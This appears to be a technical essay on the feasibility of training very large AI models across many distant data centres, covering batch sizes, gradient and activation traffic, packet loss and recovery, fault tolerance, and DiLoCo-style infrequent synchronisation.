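*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) compared AdamW and Muon directly, training models with up to 72 billion weights on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, in batches of 25 million to 100 million tokens. AdamW got worse as the batch grew, while Muon and a third optimiser, SOAP, stayed stable and needed no more text. Runs with larger batches often lagged early and caught up later, which fits what Zhou and colleagues saw.

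Mixture-of-experts models may also tolerate larger batches than the dense models Bergsma and colleagues trained. Khona and colleagues point out that each expert learns only from the tokens the model sends to it. In Epoch AI's model about one weight in 18 is active, so an average expert would see about 60 million of the batch's 1.1 billion tokens. Only the parts that every token passes through would have to tolerate the full batch.

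These runs allow a rough check on the extrapolation. If the square-root rule holds, DeepSeek's batch of 94.4 million tokens for a 33-trillion-token run corresponds to about 740 million for a run of 2,000 trillion. DeepSeek-V3's 63 million gives nearly the same result, and Trinity Large's 134 million gives about 1.5 billion. Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 billion falls within this range. This supports the figure only weakly, because developers also choose batch sizes to suit their hardware, and a batch size that worked is not necessarily the critical batch size.

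A run of this size would also need about 60 times as much text as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, so the developer might have to train the model on the same text several times. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the noise in small-batch gradients probably helps a model that trains on repeated data. A batch of a billion tokens would remove most of that noise, which could make the model worse.

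The table shows how the slowdown caused by distance depends on batch size. It keeps everything else in Epoch AI's design fixed and assumes no overlap.

| Batch size (tokens) | Source | Computing per step | Delay (24 ms) as a share | Whole exchange as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 million | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 s | 9% | 79% |
| 94 million | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.41 s | 6% | 53% |
| 134 million | Trinity Large | 0.58 s | 4% | 37% |
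| 300 million | Schaipp's formula | 1.3 s | 2% | 17% |
| 740 million | DeepSeek's runs, scaled up | 3.2 s | 0.8% | 7% |
| 1.1 billion | Epoch AI | 4.8 s | 0.5% | 4.5% |

With DeepSeek-V3's batch, the delay alone is 9 per cent of the step, and extra bandwidth cannot reduce it. The top three rows are pessimistic, because the developers chose these batches for runs with 60 to 140 times less text. A batch of 63 million tokens would also leave each of the 3.7 million chips only 17 tokens per step. Even a single site would probably struggle to keep its chips busy with so few, so distance would not cause all the lost time.

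More direct lines could cut the 24-millisecond delay by about half, but would need more cable. The ring takes that long because it visits every site in turn. The two sites farthest apart on Epoch AI's list, in Illinois and New Jersey, are only about 1,250 kilometres from each other, and a signal could go there and back in 12.5 milliseconds.

### Model size, number of sites and overlap

The share of weights that is active matters more than the total number. A dense model with 4 trillion weights would use the same amount of computing per token as Epoch AI's model, but its gradients would take only 11 milliseconds to send. The whole exchange would take 35 milliseconds, or 0.7 per cent of the step. Exchanges take longer for sparser models. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro about one weight in 33 is active, and a model with that ratio and 4 trillion active weights would need about 370 milliseconds per exchange,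 nearly 8 per cent of the step.

Making the model larger without changing this ratio has a milder effect. Doubling the number of weights while keeping the total computation the same would halve the amount of training text. By the square-root rule, the batch would then shrink to about 780 million tokens. Each step would take 6.7 seconds and each exchange about 410 milliseconds, or 6 per cent of the step.

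Using the chips more efficiently also raises the exchange's share of each step, because it shortens the computing but not the exchange. Past runs have reached between 17 and 55 per cent of the chips' peak speed. At 55 per cent, a step would take 2.6 seconds and the exchange would take up about 8 per cent of it, although the whole run would finish much sooner.

Epoch AI assumes 16 bits for each gradient, which may be too few. DeepSeek halved the traffic for its experts' gradients by rounding them to 16 bits, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports that it gave up ring-based addition because rounding errors build up when machines add low-precision numbers one after another. Instead, the machines exchange the unsummed pieces first, and each then adds up its share at 32 bits. On a ring of 23 sites, most of those pieces would pass through several other sites, which would multiply the traffic. The simplest alternative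 is to keep the ring and send 32 bits. That doubles the data, so the exchange takes about 410 milliseconds, or 8.5 per cent of the step, unless the developer doubles the bandwidth. With only 23 sites, however, the rounding errors at 16 bits may be small enough to ignore.

Developers may also find ways to send less data between sites. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on an optimiser in the same family as Muon, notes that shrinking the gradient exchange is most valuable when the links between groups of chips are much slower than the links within each group, as they are when the groups are at different sites.

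The number of sites hardly affects the exchange time if the ring stays the same length. By the formula above, the exchange would take about 160 milliseconds with four sites and 205 with 23, and with more sites it would approach 215 milliseconds plus the switching delays. The smallest site's network connections limit the number of sites. Every site has to send the full traffic of two ring links, 12 petabits per second, however few chips it has. Each rack can send 28.8 terabits per second, so a site needs at least 417 racks, which draw about 80 megawatts. Ten gigawatts could therefore supply about 120 sites at most, and fewer in practice, because the chips within each site also need to communicate.

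Epoch AI's calculation doesn't include any overlap between computing and sending gradients, which would make training across sites faster. The backward pass takes about two thirds of the computing time, or more than 3 seconds of a 4.8-second step. The network could send nearly all the gradients during that time, so distance would add little more than the 24 milliseconds after the last gradients are ready. With DeepSeek-V3's batch, the backward pass would last only 0.18 seconds, slightly less than the 0.19 seconds needed to send the gradients. Even with the best possible overlap, the step would be about 13 per cent longer than at a single site. These figures are optimistic because, when a developer splits the batch into microbatches, the gradients are complete only during the last one, so the time available for overlap can be much shorter.

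### Failures, congestion and security

Epoch AI's calculation allows for about one lost packet per exchange, which adds a millisecond, but not for broken machines. At the rate of interruptions on Meta's Prometheus, a run with 3.7 million chips would be interrupted every 46 seconds, or about every ten steps. A single site with as many chips would be interrupted just as often, so distance adds only the failures of the long links and the extra work of restarting 23 sites together.

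A ring can keep working after one cable is cut. In the example with four sites, the first part of the gradients never uses the link between D and A. If that link breaks, the software can send all four parts along the remaining three links. With 23 sites, each link would then carry only about 5 per cent more data than before, provided the software switches over quickly. A second cut would split the sites into two groups that cannot reach each other.

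Epoch AI also assumes that the gradients always travel at the full 6 petabits per second. If the links reached only 80 per cent of that, the exchange would take about 265 milliseconds and miss the 5 per cent target. Congestion could also begin inside the sites. The smallest site, at 300 megawatts, has about 1,530 racks, which could together send 44 petabits per second. With Meta's typical oversubscription of 4.5:1, less than 10 of those petabits would leave the buildings each second, short of the 12 that the ring requires. Epoch AI suggests that other devices on the site could add up the gradients instead of the racks, which would halve the load on the racks' connections.

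The start of training also adds a little time, because developers usually begin with small batches and each step still needs a full exchange. If the first 1 per cent of the text were processed at a tenth of the final batch size, the exchanges in that phase would take about 11 hours.

The design includes no security measures, although each of the 23 sites holds a complete copy of the weights. Epoch AI budgets no money for guarding the sites or encrypting the links, and no time for the delay that encryption may add.

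The design has no pipeline traffic because each site can hold the whole model. Even the smallest site has about 110,000 chips, so a copy of the model at two bytes per weight would take up only 1.3 gigabytes on each chip. If a developer did split the layers between sites, the sites would have to exchange activations for every token. That traffic grows in proportion to the batch, so the large batch that makes the gradient exchange feasible would not reduce the bandwidth it needs.

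## Which traffic crosses the long links, and what happens when packets are lost

If a developer splits the model's layers between sites, rather than giving each site a full copy as in Epoch AI's analysis, the long links carry activations instead of gradients. This changes how much data the links carry and how often the chips wait for it.

### Gradients or activations

With data parallelism between two sites, each site sends one number for every weight of the model in each step. With pipeline parallelism, the sites exchange a list of numbers for every token in the batch. The length of the list is the model's width, which is 16,384 for the largest version of Llama 3. Pipeline parallelism therefore sends less data when

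B < N / d

where B is the batch size in tokens, N the number of weights and d the width. Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025), in *CrossPipe*, calculate N / d for several models. It is about 25 million tokens for Llama 3 with 405 billion weights and 96 million for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek used batches of 63 million tokens, so splitting its layers between two sites would send about a third less data than exchanging gradients.

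Mixture-of-experts models have a higher threshold because extra experts add weights without widening the activations. For example, Mixtral 8x7B has the same width as the dense Mistral 7B, but its threshold is 11.4 million tokens instead of 1.8 million.

The formula assumes that each token crosses the link once in each direction, but in many pipelines it crosses more often. At the start and end of each step, some groups of chips have no work yet or no work left. To reduce this idle time, developers split the model into small chunks of layers and assign them to the groups in rotation, so a token may pass back and forth between two groups many times.

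If a 62-layer model is split across two sites, with 31 consecutive layers at each, a batch of 44 microbatches sends 88 messages over the link per step, one in each direction for every microbatch. If the layers alternate between the sites, the link carries about 5,400. The form of data parallelism that Meta uses needs two exchanges per layer, one to collect the layer's weights and one to add up its gradients. That makes 124 exchanges per step, however many microbatches there are, and the chips can keep computing during nearly all of them.

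### Meta's measurements

Li and colleagues report that Meta uses data parallelism between buildings in its runs on more than 100,000 chips. In these runs, 11.3 per cent of the traffic goes from one building to another, and 99 per cent of the messages between buildings arrive within 85 microseconds.

To study longer, lower-bandwidth links, they connected clusters of H100 chips through an optical network that could include spools of up to 500 kilometres of fibre. They created oversubscription by switching off links. With 4 of the 48 links between two clusters left on, the ratio was 16:1. They also simulated a run on 100,000 chips with software that tracks individual packets. They used the fibre spools to time single exchanges between chips, while the results on how distance slows whole training steps come from the simulator.

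| Test | Oversubscription | Faster between buildings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 17 billion weights, 64 chips | 16:1 | data parallelism | 28% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, 128 experts, 128 chips | 16:1 | pipeline parallelism | 49% |
| Dense model, 100,000 simulated chips | 4 times Meta's usual ratio | data parallelism | up to 6.6% |

In the dense test, the two methods performed about equally well up to a ratio of 4:1. Halving the batch from 176 text sequences to 88 closed the gap between them, and with still smaller batches pipeline parallelism was faster. A smaller batch has fewer microbatches, which reduces pipeline traffic but doesn't change the size of the gradients. In the mixture-of-experts test, gradient traffic grew in proportion to the number of experts while pipeline traffic stayed the same.

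These percentages would probably not carry over to the largest runs. The batches held about 1.4 million tokens in the dense test and half a million in the mixture-of-experts test, while recent large runs use tens of millions. The dense test also ran on a separate research cluster where software throttled the links.

Chen and colleagues reach a different conclusion about dense models. In their simulation of Llama 3 405B on two sites, pipeline parallelism was up to three times as fast as data parallelism when the link carried 4 gigabytes per second. The advantage shrank as bandwidth grew and disappeared by about 1,000 gigabytes per second. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the schedules. Meta's schedule for the 100,000-chip run gives each chunk a single layer, which leads to hundreds of crossings per step, while Chen and colleagues chose the best schedule for each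 link.

Li and colleagues also wrote ScaleAcross Explorer, a program that searches for the fastest arrangement for a given model, batch and network. For the mixture-of-experts model on two clusters 10 kilometres apart, it found settings 9 to 54 per cent faster than those Meta's engineers had tuned by hand, partly by using larger chunks and fewer microbatches. For the simulated 100,000-chip run, the improvement was only 1 to 8 per cent, because that run already used the better kind of traffic between buildings.

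Epoch AI's hypothetical run has 72 trillion weights and a batch of 1.1 billion tokens. By the same formula, pipeline parallelism would send less data over each link than data parallelism if the model's width were below about 65,000, four times that of Llama 3 405B. Epoch AI's choice of data parallelism may therefore not need the least bandwidth.

### Why the cost of a millisecond varies so much

In the simulated run on 100,000 chips, Li and colleagues raised the delay between buildings from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond, equivalent to moving them from 10 to 200 kilometres apart. Each training step then took 7 per cent longer with data parallelism and 10 per cent longer with pipeline parallelism.

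Another simulation had 8,192 chips in two buildings, with 1,024 chips in each data-parallel group. There, the same millisecond of delay made training several times slower. Li and colleagues do not state the exact slowdown, but their chart's scale runs to ten times the baseline.

The size of the groups explains much of the difference. The chips in a group exchange data around a ring, which takes 1,023 rounds for 1,024 chips. In each round a chip passes on only a thousandth of a layer's data, so travel time makes up most of the total.

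The number of exchanges matters too. The model had only two pipeline groups of 31 layers each, so each group needed 62 exchanges per step, or about 63,000 rounds. Li and colleagues also simulated the same number of chips with 16 pipeline groups and data-parallel rings of 128. Each group then had about four layers and needed about eight exchanges, or roughly 1,000 rounds, and a millisecond of delay lengthened the step by a fifth at most. Few rounds wait for the full millisecond, because most neighbours in a ring are in the same building. If all 63,000 rounds in the two-group arrangement waited that long, they would take more than a minute.

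A developer can avoid this by combining gradients inside each building first and sending only the totals over the long link, as NVIDIA did between its two sites. Li and colleagues tried a version of this on the dense model. It was 6.8 per cent faster than the standard method at 16:1, but slightly slower when the links had more capacity. The chips that exchange the totals need memory for a complete set of gradients, so the researchers had to use smaller microbatches, and the chips were less busy. They expect this drawback to disappear in very large runs, which often need microbatches of a single sequence anyway.

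Meta's simulations of a whole run cover delays only up to 2 milliseconds, while the delay between Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses is at least 5.6 milliseconds. NVIDIA's result at a 21-millisecond round trip suggests that the arrangement of the groups matters more than the distance.

### Pipeline schedules for long links

Link delay can also slow a pipeline at every microbatch. A common schedule alternates strictly between one forward pass and one backward pass. This saves memory, because a chip must store each microbatch's activations until its backward pass. But a site cannot start its next forward pass until the gradients for an earlier microbatch have come back over the long link. Chen and colleagues show that, under this schedule, the number of link crossings a training step must wait for grows in proportion to the number of microbatches.

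The CrossPipe software measures a link's delay and bandwidth and reorders tasks so that chips do useful work while they wait. In tests on a supercomputer, with artificial delays added between two halves of a pipeline, it cut training time by up to 33.6 per cent compared with conventional schedules that used the same amount of memory.

Extra memory helps further, because the chips can start more forward passes before the first gradients return. In one test, the signal took twice as long to cross the link as a forward pass took to compute. With twice the memory for activations and twice the batch size, CrossPipe took 0.115 seconds per microbatch, about the same as the best conventional schedule with no delay (0.118 seconds). Reordering can therefore hide latency almost completely. When limited bandwidth caused the delay instead, the best time was 0.144 seconds, because transfers still had to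 queue for the link.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPipe*, tested a similar idea on 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips in three data centres joined by 120 kilometres of optical links. They estimate the delay that extra forward passes can hide as

T_overlap = ΔN × (T_F + T_B) / 2

where ΔN is the number of extra forward passes at the start of the step, and T_F and T_B are the times for one forward and one backward pass. The chips' memory limits ΔN. Compared with strict alternation, their schedule cut the share of time that chips sat idle by up to 79 per cent and shortened the average step by about 9 per cent.

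### How packets get lost

All these results assume that the data arrives. Networks send it in packets, which are typically about 4 kilobytes in training clusters. A switch stores packets while the line they need is busy and discards new ones when its memory is full.

Training clusters use RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which network cards write data straight into another machine's memory without involving its processor. The cards, designed for the short distances inside a data centre, also detect losses and resend data. *LCMP* (2026), a paper on routing between data centres, points out that over a long link, feedback about congestion is out of date by the time it reaches the sender. *MatchRDMA* (2026) adds that a longer path holds more data in transit, which makes both loss and inefficient resending more likely.

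*Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* simulates a typical collision between local and long-distance traffic. Two sites with 32 chips each are 5 milliseconds apart. A 250-megabyte gradient message arrives while eight chips at the destination are exchanging 4 gigabytes among themselves. The local traffic has priority, so the incoming packets pile up in the switch. Its memory fills past 20 megabytes and overflows, and about 91 per cent of the packets are lost. The local exchange ends after about 10 milliseconds, but the sender has to resend most of the message and finishes after 32.5 milliseconds, compared with 19.8 if no packets had been lost.

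These collisions are hard to avoid through scheduling, because developers deliberately overlap the exchanges to keep the chips busy. One late message can also delay the whole run. *Reimagining RDMA Through the Lens of ML* (2025) explains that synchronisation turns even rare packet losses into stalls of a full step.

### What a lost packet costs

RDMA usually recovers lost data with a method called go-back-N. When a packet is lost, the sender resends that packet and everything after it, including packets that arrived safely. The waste therefore depends on how much the sender has sent by the time it detects the loss.

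A card that sends 400 gigabits per second over a 10-kilometre link has about 1,200 packets in transit during a round trip. If one packet in 5,000 is lost, the card resends about one packet for every four it delivers. Over 200 kilometres, it has about 24,000 packets in transit and, at the same loss rate, resends nearly five for every one it delivers. Real connections often limit data in transit to less than this, which reduces both resending and speed.

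Li and colleagues simulated this method on the dense model with a packet loss rate of 0.02 per cent. The table shows how much longer a step takes when the delay between buildings is 1 millisecond instead of 50 microseconds.

| Traffic between buildings | No packets lost | 0.02% of packets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1.07 times | 1.30 times |
| Pipeline parallelism | 1.10 times | 1.93 times |

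Over short distances, with 50 microseconds of delay, even a packet loss rate of 0.2 per cent lengthened the training step by only a few per cent. Packet loss slows pipeline parallelism more than data parallelism because a late activation leaves the next group of chips idle, and this can happen at every microbatch. With data parallelism, most exchanges have time to recover while the chips compute.

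### How often packets go missing

Khalilov, Shen and colleagues at ETH Zürich, NVIDIA and Microsoft (*SDR-RDMA*, 2025) measured packet losses on a link of about 350 kilometres between data centres in Lugano and Lausanne, Switzerland. The loss rate varied by up to a factor of 1,000 between trials with packets of the same size. It was also higher for larger packets, which suggests that congested switches on the internet provider's side caused most of the losses. Companies with their own fibre can achieve far lower loss rates.

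| Link | Packets lost |
|---|---|
| Lugano to Lausanne, provider's link, 1-kilobyte packets | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Lugano to Lausanne, provider's link, 8-kilobyte packets | 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 10 |
| Meta's simulation | 1 in 5,000 |
| Microsoft's private optical networks, at best | 1 in 100 million |
| Epoch AI's assumption | about 1 in 30 billion |

Epoch AI assumes that fewer than one bit in 10¹⁵ arrives damaged, which gives the figure in the last row for 4-kilobyte packets. This covers errors in the fibre and equipment but not packets that a full switch drops, which are the main danger when long-distance and local traffic meet.

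Epoch AI's plan would still work at the loss rate in Meta's simulation if the cards resent only the missing packets. In each of the 22 rounds of the exchange, a link carries about 1.5 billion packets. About 300,000 of these would be lost, and about 60 would be lost again when resent. The sites are on average 209 kilometres apart along the ring, so resending twice would take about 4 milliseconds. Over the whole exchange this would add about 90 milliseconds, raising the exchange's share of the step from 4.5 to 6.4 per cent.

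With go-back-N at 400 gigabits per second per connection, the same losses would multiply the traffic about sixfold, and the exchange would take about a quarter of the step. At Microsoft's lowest loss rate, even go-back-N would add less than 0.1 per cent to the traffic. A developer with private fibre therefore mostly has to worry about congestion at its own sites.

### Recovering from losses and avoiding them

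Many network cards can already resend only the missing packets, a method called selective repeat. But each resend still takes at least one round trip, and the same packet can be lost more than once. Khalilov and colleagues calculated that, at loss rates above 1 in 10,000, a 128-megabyte message sent 3,750 kilometres with selective repeat takes 3 to 10 times as long.

The alternative is erasure coding, in which the sender adds redundant data to every message so that the receiver can reconstruct missing packets without asking for them again. This uses extra bandwidth even when no packets are lost. Erasure coding works best when the travel time is long compared with the time needed to send the message. For very large messages, selective repeat is better because the sender can resend lost packets while it is still sending the rest. Over 3,750 kilometres, selective repeat becomes better for messages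 larger than about 32 gigabytes.

Choosing and tuning the right method made messages arrive up to 5 times sooner on average. Ordinary network cards do not offer erasure coding, and new card designs take three to four years. Khalilov and colleagues therefore built software that runs such methods on a programmable card NVIDIA already sells. Li and colleagues recommend considering redundant data for distances beyond about 20 kilometres.

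Long links also limit the speed of each connection, as Shokarev's test showed. When NVIDIA's ConnectX-6 card spreads packets over several paths, it can keep at most 512 of them, or about 2 megabytes, in transit per connection. Li and colleagues divide 2 megabytes by a one-way delay of 1 millisecond and get 16 gigabits per second. The acknowledgement's return trip doubles the delay, so 8 gigabits per second is more realistic.

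Spreading packets over several paths avoids overloading any one of them, and it was faster in simulations with 50 microseconds of delay. With 1 millisecond of delay and at most four connections per pair of chips, it slowed the training step by up to 11 per cent compared with keeping each connection on a single path. Adding connections solves the problem until the network cards and switches run out of resources to manage them.

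Meta avoids most losses in production by using communication software that limits how much data the chips send at once, and main switches with unusually large memories. For its runs across buildings, it turned off congestion control, the usual data-centre method in which switches mark packets when their queues grow and the senders then slow down. In the simulations, turning it off mattered only on heavily oversubscribed links, where it shortened the step by 0.9 per cent at 100 microseconds of delay and 1.5 per cent at 1 millisecond. Li and colleagues expect larger differences when several jobs share the network.

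A network can also prevent losses by making senders pause before a switch overflows. Data keeps arriving for one round trip after the switch sends the pause signal, so the switch needs enough memory to hold it. For a 400-gigabit line between sites 1,000 kilometres apart, that is about 500 megabytes per queue, more than ordinary switches have. Over the 120 kilometres in GeoPipe's test, it is 60 megabytes. Dai and colleagues deliberately created congestion on their link and saw no resent packets, because the optical equipment had large memories and could pause the senders.

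For longer distances, *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* proposes storing excess packets at the destination. A switch that would otherwise discard a packet from the long link sends it to a nearby machine with spare memory, which forwards it when the line is free. In simulated training, this shortened the step by up to about 5 per cent, which is roughly what a well-run data-parallel job could lose to collisions and much less than the near-doubling that Li and colleagues found for pipeline traffic with go-back-N.

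### Carrying on when machines fail

A broken machine delays training much more than a lost packet does. In ordinary synchronous training, when one machine fails, all the chips have to stop and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes at that scale and that a restart takes up to 10 minutes. If every restart took the full 10 minutes, 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 per cent, would go into training.

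One solution is to use data parallelism between buildings. In a test on about 98,000 H100 chips in four buildings, 12 complete copies of a model trained in parallel, each on 8,192 chips in a single building. During normal training, only gradients passed between copies. If a machine fails, its copy drops out and the other 11 continue. When the copy is ready to return, it loads the current weights from a healthy copy while the others train the next step. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zeros, receives the same total as the others and applies the same update, so its weights match theirs again.

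Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a failure stops the whole run for 3 minutes instead of 10. The run continues with 11 of its 12 copies for the other 7 minutes, so about 80 per cent of the time goes into training. The 3-minute estimate seems to include the effect of two fixes that the team had not yet tested at full scale. In the test, the failure stopped training for about 3 minutes and the copy's return stopped it for another 100 seconds, which gives about 72 per cent by the same calculation.

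The method suits distant sites for two reasons. The ring that adds up the gradients has only 12 members, so each exchange takes 22 rounds instead of thousands. Also, if a cable breaks or a whole site loses power, the copies of the model at other sites can continue training. A run that splits the layers between sites would have to stop, because each site needs the layers held at the others. That is a reason to use data parallelism between sites even where pipeline parallelism would send less data.

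Dropping copies of the model changes how much text it sees in each step. In experiments on 256 chips, Salpekar and colleagues removed up to three copies at once for as long as 4,000 steps and found no distinguishable loss of quality by the end of training. The full-scale test was short and used buildings that were close together. Nobody has yet published a test of this method with sites hundreds of kilometres apart.

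## Training methods that synchronise only occasionally

Every method described so far keeps the copies of the model identical, so the sites must exchange data at every step. A developer can instead let each site train alone for many steps and synchronise only occasionally. This reduces traffic and removes almost all the time lost to delay between sites. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so training no longer gives the same result as it would at a single site.

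### How DiLoCo works

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", in 2023. All sites start a round with the same weights. Each site then trains on its own text for H steps with an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW, without communicating with the others. At the end of the round, each site calculates how far each weight has moved, and the sites average these movements in an all-reduce. A second, outer optimiser treats the average as a gradient and applies it to the weights from the start of the round. All sites start the next round from the resulting weights.

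Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, write a round as two equations, here in slightly simplified notation:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

θ_next = OuterOpt(θ_start, Δ)

M is the number of sites, θ_start is the weights at the start of the round, θ_m is the weights at site m after H steps, and Σ is the sum over all sites. Δ is the "outer gradient".

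Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and ends the round at 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. The movements are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average, Δ, is 0.08. If the outer optimiser only subtracts Δ, the new weight is 0.92, the plain average of the two. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been falling for several rounds ends up somewhat below 0.92. In the 2023 experiments, this produced a much better model than plain averaging.

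DiLoCo synchronises once every H training steps, which divides the total traffic by H. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), DiLoCo's inventors could raise H to 500 with only a small loss of quality. Volunteer projects adopted the method quickly. Prime Intellect, a company that organises such projects, used its own version, OpenDiLoCo, to train a model across two continents and three countries, and kept the chips computing 90 to 95 per cent of the time. In its later INTELLECT-1 run, the machines trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7, so they were idle for roughly a sixth of the time.

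### Sending the weights in fragments

INTELLECT-1 lost those 7 minutes because plain DiLoCo sends everything at once. A model with 12 billion 16-bit weights takes up 192 gigabits. Sending it once takes 96 seconds at 2 gigabits per second (Gbps) and 38 seconds at 5 Gbps, and the link is then idle until the next round.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, spread the traffic out by dividing the weights into fragments and synchronising these at different steps. With 24 fragments and H = 24, one fragment is synchronised at every step, and each fragment still goes 24 steps between exchanges. The same two equations apply, one fragment at a time. The sites also keep training while a fragment is being sent, and apply the averaged result a few steps later. A short overlap hardly changes the quality of the model.

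The table shows how much time chips at two sites would spend waiting if they trained the 12-billion-weight model with 5 seconds of computing per step.

| Method | Waiting at 2 Gbps | Waiting at 5 Gbps |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 95% | 88% |
| DiLoCo, H = 24 | 44% | 24% |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 16% | 7% |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | 4% | 1.5% |
| 24 fragments, H = 24, with overlap | none | none |

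A fragment is 8 gigabits, so sending it at 2 Gbps takes 4 seconds, which fits within a 5-second step. With eight sites in a ring, each link carries 1.75 times as much data, so a fragment takes 7 seconds. The chips would have to wait again unless the developer raised H or compressed the data. Overlap lets a fragment arrive late, but it cannot help if fragments are produced faster than the link can send them.

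Douillard, Rush and colleagues compressed the outer gradients of a 2-billion-weight model by rounding them from 16 bits to 4, which raised the prediction error by 0.09 per cent. Rounding them to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent.

Distance has almost no effect in these calculations. A signal takes about 45 milliseconds to cross 4,500 kilometres of fibre and return, around 1 per cent of the time needed to send a fragment at 2 Gbps. Distance also matters little in the ten-gigawatt design. With DeepSeek-V3's batch size, a full gradient exchange there would add 79 per cent to each 0.27-second step. Exchanging one fragment in 24 would take about 31 milliseconds, including 23 of signal delay, and the chips could keep computing throughout.

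### Sites that never wait for each other

Streaming DiLoCo still needs all the sites to keep the same pace, so if one slows down or fails, the others wait at the next exchange. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes this dependence.

It divides the chips into "learners", each of which holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own. A separate program, the synchroniser, holds the shared version of the weights and applies the outer optimiser. It runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. After every step, each learner sends the synchroniser a short message with the number of steps and tokens it has processed. Updating a fragment then works as follows:

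1. The synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of the tests the quorum was one.
2. It waits a little longer, for a "grace window", so that slower learners can join.
3. It collects the fragment from the learners that reported and averages their changes. Learners count for more if they have processed more text, and more still if they did so in fewer steps.
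4. It applies the outer optimiser and sends the new fragment to all learners. Each learner replaces its own version and carries on training.

The grace window uses time that the link would otherwise waste. Douillard, Rush and colleagues allow an exchange to overlap with two training steps and define the spare time as

slack = 2 × t_step − (t_quorum + t_sync)

where t_step is the length of a step, t_quorum the time until the quorum is complete and t_sync the time to synchronise the fragment. If a step takes 5 seconds, the quorum half a second and the synchronisation 4 seconds, the slack is 5.5 seconds, and the grace window can use most of it.

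In a test of the window on two generations of Google's TPU chips, the slowest of the eight learners ran 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the researchers added further random variation.

| Synchroniser waits for | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| One learner, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| One learner, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

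Without the window, the synchroniser usually merged one learner at a time, and the model was much worse, especially at questions about images. With the window, the chips never waited, and the model scored as well as it did in the run that waited for every learner.

Averaging also weakens updates as the number of learners grows. Different learners' updates are nearly at right angles to each other, so the average of 16 is about a quarter as long as a single update. One remedy is to average the directions and lengths separately and then combine them. In a small model with 16 learners, this raised the text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6.

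A learner that has been away for a long time has to copy the weights and optimiser state from a healthy one, which is about three times as much data as the weights alone. For the copy to finish within 24 steps without stopping the other learners, the link needs spare capacity for three extra fragments per step, so a link that is only just fast enough for normal training is too slow for a quick recovery.

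Other researchers remove the central synchroniser. Koneputugodage et al. (2026) replace the exact average with "gossip", in which each worker averages with only a few others at a time. Part of the averaging runs while the chips compute, and the chips wait during a shorter part that pulls the copies of the model closer together. The developer can adjust the balance between the two. Pluralis Research's *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* adds that the workers have to average weights, because training would diverge if they gossiped only gradients.

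### The run across four regions

Douillard, Rush and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-weight model with one learner in the American Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. The run was about as fast as one using the same method with all eight learners in one data centre, because synchronising a fragment always took less time than a training step.

In the announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) says that the system trained the model more than 20 times faster than ordinary data parallelism, the conventional way to synchronise, over the same slow links of 2 to 5 Gbps. The paper puts the gap at "10-20x" or more and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", since a company planning a large run would reserve enough bandwidth in advance.

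Simple arithmetic gives a speedup of about 20 times. Data parallelism sends the gradients for all the weights at every step, while Decoupled DiLoCo sends one fragment, a 24th as much. If the link is so slow that sending a fragment takes nearly a whole training step, data parallelism must take up to about 24 times as long. The advantage disappears on a link that can carry the full gradients, as in NVIDIA's two-site run.

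The announcement's other headline figure is that eight data centres need 0.84 Gbps with Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 198 Gbps with data parallelism. Both numbers come from a simulation of a 5-billion-weight model with one second of computing per step. The 0.84 Gbps figure assumes 4-bit numbers; the paper's figure for 16 bits is 3.3 Gbps.

Even that figure looks low. In a ring of eight sites, sending a 24th of the weights at 16 bits puts 5.8 gigabits on each link per step, which requires 5.8 Gbps if a step lasts one second. The simulation seems to allow each fragment two steps to arrive but leave out the traffic from the next fragment, which is already being sent. If both methods overlap communication with computation perfectly, less frequent exchanges reduce the bandwidth needed 24-fold and compression reduces it another 4-fold, or roughly 100-fold in all. Epoch AI gives the same figure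 for Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers.

Much longer distances would change little, because bandwidth would still matter far more than delay. Suppose a developer trained a model with 32 billion weights at two clusters 14,500 kilometres apart, more than a third of the Earth's circumference, joined by a 25 Gbps link. A signal would take at least 72 milliseconds to travel between them through ordinary fibre. Sending the whole model at 16 bits per weight would take about 20 seconds, nearly 300 times as long, and sending a fragment containing one 24th of it would take less than a second.

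### Training through failures

For a company that owns its fibre, tolerating machine failures may be a bigger benefit than saving bandwidth. Douillard, Rush and colleagues designed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to keep machine failures from stopping a run. They simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 2.4 million chips, that means a chip fails every 13 seconds on average. The table gives goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful steps.

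| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, stops until repaired | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One learner, continues without the failed part | 88% | 69% | 40% |
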